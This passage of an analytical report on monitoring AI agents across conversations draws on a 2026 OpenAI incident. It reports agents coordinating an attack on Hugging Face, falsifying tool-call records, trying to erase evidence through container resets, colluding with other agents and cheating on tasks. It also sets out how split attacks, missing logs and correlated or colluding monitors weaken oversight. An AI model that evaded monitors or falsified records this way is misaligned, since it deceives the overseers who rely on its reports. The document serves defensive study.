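Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI let them investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the message boards that agents had used during training in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The account of the four warnings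 and the claim about OpenAI's monitors therefore come from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators' data improved over three visits. By the end of the first, they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third, they had about 1,300 and could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them. They discovered only then that agents had altered some records. Even the larger set lacked almost 10% of the agents' activity on the board, partly because some transcripts had gaps or ended early. The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves and left most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes.

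### One transcript or many

In the espionage campaign, the evidence was spread across sessions. If each task really did look legitimate, running a per-context monitor on more of them would have helped little, and Anthropic needed a way to examine them together. However, the claim that the tasks looked legitimate is Anthropic's own judgement, which nobody outside the company has been able to test. Some of the work involved trying stolen passwords on other organisations' systems, and a stricter monitor might have flagged the claim that this was security testing as doubtful.

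In OpenAI's case, a single transcript could have been enough to reveal the attack. The attack was neither rare nor brief, and although the agents divided the work, many of the pieces were clearly incriminating. The main failures were that no chain-of-thought monitor covered the tests and that staff didn't act on the warnings they had.

Investigators still needed many transcripts to understand what had happened. One transcript could show that an agent was attacking Hugging Face, but not that 700 agents were or who was organising them. Wijk and colleagues could follow the large joint projects only once they had enough transcripts to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them.

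OpenAI might also have caught the agents from the package store's records, without reading any transcripts. In the part of the store that held the main message board, the agents' messages and pieces of files made up about 1.2 million of some 20 million entries. Most of the remaining entries seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and after a first inspection, the investigators judged that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. A simple check of what agents were storing there could have exposed the problem, regardless of which agents were involved or what they wrote in their reasoning.

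## What limits monitoring across contexts: records, privacy, several providers and shared blind spots

Checking the package store could have exposed OpenAI's agents only if the store's records were accurate. The agents had the means to falsify some of their records, and a few hundred of them had a reason to do so.

### Records that agents can alter

Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any agent had succeeded in deleting or editing messages in the store. But agents had gained administrator rights over the computers it ran on by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the store's contents until 20 July. The agents could have changed entries before then.

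The transcripts were less reliable. In about 7% of those the investigators examined, an agent had falsified the record of at least one tool call, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word printed a different one. The true share is probably higher, because the AI agents that searched for such cases missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Subtler falsifications would also be harder to find.

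Keeping logs where agents can't reach them worked to some extent here. Several agents considered deleting the logs inside their own containers (the closed-off environments they worked in) and correctly concluded that the real transcript was somewhere else. But secure storage doesn't help when an entry is false before it reaches the log. The agents had tampered with the part of the system that ran their commands and reported the results, so the outside log recorded a false report.

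A defender therefore also needs records from an independent source. A network gateway can log how much data leaves a machine, and the service at the other end can log who signs in. If a transcript shows an agent waiting for ten minutes while the gateway shows its machine uploading two gigabytes, something is wrong with the transcript or the machine. To avoid a mismatch, the agent would have to falsify both records consistently. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as clocks that disagree or background updates that the transcript doesn't mention.

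Independent records can also reveal gaps. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages from the message board back to the transcripts and found nearly all of them. If they had found all 100, the 3/n rule would have put the share of messages missing from the transcripts below about 3%. This check can't reveal agents that communicated only outside the board, and some agents did exchange files through outside services.

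Some of the gaps occurred because a container reset erased the latest part of the transcript, along with the agent's own memory of it. Agents tried to trigger such resets to erase evidence that they had come across the answer to their task. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, although a successful one might have left no trace.

How much missing records matter depends on how the monitor works. If a split attack has ten pieces, and each has a 10% chance of being missing from the records, a monitor that needs all ten will have them only 35% of the time. A monitor that adds up weak scores is affected much less. In the earlier example of an attack with 100 pieces, losing ten at random would lower the chance of detection from 75% to about 70%. An agent that could choose which records to falsify would lower that chance far more, since it would start with the most incriminating ones.

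### Keeping and comparing people's conversations

To link accounts, a provider has to keep its users' conversations and compare them. Most of these users have done nothing wrong, and many have written about their health, their work or their families.

Providers limit how long they keep such data. Other companies' programs use OpenAI's models through an interface called an API. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept records of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could choose *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI processed their requests without storing them. European data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for a legitimate purpose.

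A slow attack can last longer than a provider keeps its records. Suppose the 100 pieces arrive evenly over 300 days and the provider deletes each record after 30 days. The provider then never has more than about ten pieces at once, and a test on those ten has about an 8% chance of detecting the attack, compared with 75% for a test on all 100.

The provider could get around this by deleting the text and keeping the scores. Page's cumulative sum test needs only one running total per account. But when the total raised an alarm, the auditor would have only the last 30 days of conversations to read, and the provider couldn't rescore older ones with a better monitor. For customers with zero data retention, a provider can still run a per-context monitor while it processes a request, but it has no earlier text to compare the request with. If the customer kept its own transcripts, only the customer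 can compare them.

Providers can also look for patterns across many conversations without anyone reading individual ones. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries by their embeddings and writes a description of each group. It discards groups that come from too few people, and analysts read the descriptions of the rest. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the company's rules, so a monitor that judged each one separately would have had little to flag.

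Setting a minimum size for the groups a monitoring system shows protects users' privacy, but it also makes small attacks harder to see. If a system shows only groups of at least 1,000 accounts, an attack from 50 accounts will at best appear as a small part of a larger group. And before a provider can close the accounts behind a suspicious pattern, someone has to identify them, which ends the anonymity of everyone in the group.

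Anthropic went on to use Clio for research on how people use Claude at work. In 2025, Google researchers described Urania, a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. In the simplest version of this guarantee, adding one conversation to the data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number that the provider chooses. Adding k conversations can change it by at most e^(kε). If an alarm relies only on such results, and an attack consists of k conversations, then

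recall ≤ e^(kε) × false-positive rate

With ε at 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an alarm can catch at most 1.35% of attacks that consist of three conversations. For 50 conversations the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit detection. A provider with strict differential privacy can therefore reliably find only large campaigns, however good its monitor is. The clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues instead trades privacy for detection, since it stores suspicious contexts and acts on individual requests.

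One argument for linking accounts widely is that a provider can do little without it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved that when an attacker splits an attack into common requests and sends them from accounts that nobody can connect, even a perfect monitor has to refuse many harmless users or let most attacks succeed. A shared payment card could change that by linking the accounts. With better links, staff might also read fewer conversations, because they would have fewer false leads.

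Linking conversations across accounts can wrongly group unrelated people, because everyone in an office or a student residence may share one network address. If 1% of accounts get a high suspicion score by chance, a group of 50 unrelated accounts has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. A provider that suspended the whole group would punish 49 other people for one false alarm. Linked conversations are also valuable to hackers, governments and opponents in court. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. Users who know that a provider keeps a file on them may stop asking legitimate questions about medicine or security.

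Much of the benefit of monitoring across contexts probably comes from data that reveals less than the conversations do. A provider could keep a suspicion score for every account and a record of which accounts share payment details, and open the conversations only when a group of accounts passes a threshold. The scores are still sensitive, so old ones should expire, and users should have a way to contest a suspension. Privacy objections are weaker when a company monitors its own agents, because the work belongs to the company, though the transcripts also contain employees' messages.

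### Pieces sent to different companies

An attacker can also split the pieces among several providers. Suppose four companies each receive 25 of the 100 pieces and add up the scores of those 25. With a combined false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one company detects the attack is about 33%, compared with 75% if one company had all the pieces. The four could get back to 75% by sharing only their totals, and no conversations, because the totals add up to the sum that a single company would have calculated. But they would have to know that the four accounts belong to one person, which a careful attacker would hide.

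The main channel between AI companies was not designed for this. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the first phase, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about

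- vulnerabilities, such as ways to talk a model past its safeguards,
- threats, such as the people or groups trying to manipulate a model, and
- dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking and autonomous action by models.

Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security, which includes improving their monitoring. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by early 2026 and planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the group.

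This agreement works when one company has already recognised a danger. If Anthropic identifies a group of spies, for example, it can warn OpenAI. In a well-made split attack, each company sees only harmless-looking pieces and so has no reason to warn anyone. The agreement's narrow scope spares companies a flood of weak leads, which they would soon ignore, but it also excludes the weak leads that a split attack produces.

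The closest thing to a shared defence against many-account attacks is information sharing about *adversarial distillation*, in which someone collects large numbers of a model's answers to train a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect it, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, but were unsure what they could lawfully exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists types of data that a Washington think tank considers useful for this, including account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A *hash* is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without revealing the prompt itself. This can detect an attacker who sends identical prompts to several companies,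 but not a split attack, because the pieces are different texts and even a one-word change produces a different hash. Embeddings would match related texts, but they protect users less well, since a program can often reconstruct a short text from its embedding.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is the limit that companies mention most. According to Just Security, the Forum's executive director testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's account comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. The bill would protect good-faith sharing of information about listed dangers, including a serious loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI. To use this protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted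 only to address those dangers.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles to sharing a myth. It notes that US agencies have long held that legitimate sharing about cybersecurity doesn't violate antitrust law, and it blames slow government clearinghouses instead. Both accounts can be partly true. The Forum's members have shared a good deal under existing law, but a company lawyer who is unsure whether sharing is legal will tend to advise against it, and a researcher in a hurry may not ask for approval.

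In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly protects the sharing of cyber threat data between companies, and between companies and the government. Congress has let the act lapse and revived it for short periods since its first ten years ended in 2025. It will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Just Security considers the act too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover newer AI risks. It would also be hard to argue that a harmless-looking conversation is threat data.

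Other efforts address the problem less directly. A US government centre for sharing information on AI threats was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services would exchange software vulnerabilities that AI systems had found. Sharing these vulnerabilities doesn't help anyone connect two accounts.

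AI companies had asked for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In late 2026, this request drew more attention than the antitrust questions about sharing threat data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether antitrust law should treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Asking for clear guidance on sharing threat data would be a much smaller request. But no antitrust exemption would by itself settle whether a company may pass its users' conversations to a competitor, which depends on privacy law and the company's contracts with those users.

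Even if providers shared all their records, they would miss what people do with models downloaded and run on their own computers, where no provider keeps a transcript. An attacker could use such a model for the most revealing pieces of an attack. This helps the attacker less when the difficult pieces need a stronger model than any available for download, because those pieces still have to go through a provider.

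### Monitors that miss the same things

Suppose a company has complete records and runs three monitors, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of attacks. If they always miss the same attacks, the three together still miss 10%, which is no better than one monitor.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two monitors. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

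p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The experiments used fixed true and false claims instead of agent transcripts. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights and read each model's judgements from its internal activations. With one way of reading the judgements, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies these figures to monitors.

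| Share each monitor misses | Correlation | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 7% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |

Choosing the second monitor from a different family lowers joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping both monitors in the same family but improving them so that each misses 7% lowers joint misses further, to 2.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found an equally small benefit from mixing families. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. When they read the activations another way, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more from testing the two models it is considering than from checking who made them.

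Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was hardly better than the best single model on one dataset and worse on two others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studied forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

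But a company looking for rare attacks can audit a transcript if any monitor flags it, rather than relying on a majority vote. Kohli's nine models were each wrong about 32% of the time on the main dataset, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. That is far more than the 0.004% or so expected if their errors were independent, but still much better than 32%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, against 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Auditing every transcript that any monitor flags also means more false alarms, because each monitor adds its own. None of these tests involved monitoring agents, so the exact figures may not carry over.

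### Monitors that are copies of the watched model

A company often has the same model do the work and check it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output. Models separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, when the code came in a fresh context. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when they wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

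This bias is easy to reduce. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation. Having a separate instance review the transcript avoids most of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that a judge did not favour text by its own model or family. But a company that tests its monitor only on prepared examples may miss the problem, because the bias was strongest when a model judged an action it had just taken.

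Deliberate collusion would be harder to fix. A monitor might recognise another copy of itself, or an agent with a similar aim, and decide not to report it. Nobody has shown that a company's monitors have done this. But in the July 2026 incident, agents readily helped other agents they had never met, and almost none considered warning a person.

Wijk and colleagues had to take this possibility seriously in their own investigation, because the agents that did most of their reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also produced some of the transcripts. The team used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated passes and other analyses. At that rate, 10,000 transcripts would cost $3 million. OpenAI had to raise the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

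The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people couldn't have read that much in six days.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found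 no specific evidence that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident they would have noticed.

### Strong monitors or different ones

OpenAI mainly uses its most powerful models as monitors, but also checks each transcript with other models, including older ones. A strong monitor is more likely to understand what a capable agent is doing. OpenAI also prefers strong monitors for now because most of the misbehaviour it has found comes from agents that are too eager to finish a task. Such an agent has no particular reason to protect another agent.

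Suppose the strong monitor misses 10% of attacks and an older one misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. Using both lowers the share of attacks missed from 10% to 8.4%, which hardly seems worth the extra false alarms. But if the strong monitor colludes with the attacker and lets every attack through, adding an older monitor that doesn't collude lowers the share missed from 100% to 40%. The older monitor is therefore useful mainly as insurance against collusion, and how much a company should spend on it depends on how likely it thinks collusion is.

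That insurance is incomplete, because an older model from the same company may have the same faults, particularly if the company trained one model on the other's output. The older model may also fail to follow a newer agent's work, so that its 40% becomes 70%. A strong model from another company would avoid some of these problems, but perhaps fewer than hoped, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Using one would also mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, unless the company could run the other model on its own computers.

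A company can measure how often two monitors make the same mistakes by planting test attacks and counting how many both miss. If each misses 20 out of 200, independent errors would produce about two joint misses. Eight would imply a correlation of about 0.33. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The company asks each monitor about a claim and its opposite, such as whether an agent had permission to send a file and whether it lacked permission. A monitor that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two monitors both do this on six of 100 pairs, they share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. The check can't find cases in which both monitors are consistently wrong. In the experiments, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, it exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

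Neither method is a good test for collusion, because a monitor that recognises a planted attack as a test may report it but fail to report a real one. Checks that don't use a language model avoid this problem. For example, a simple program can compare the uploads in a transcript with those in the gateway's log, and it will report a mismatch whichever model the agent runs on.
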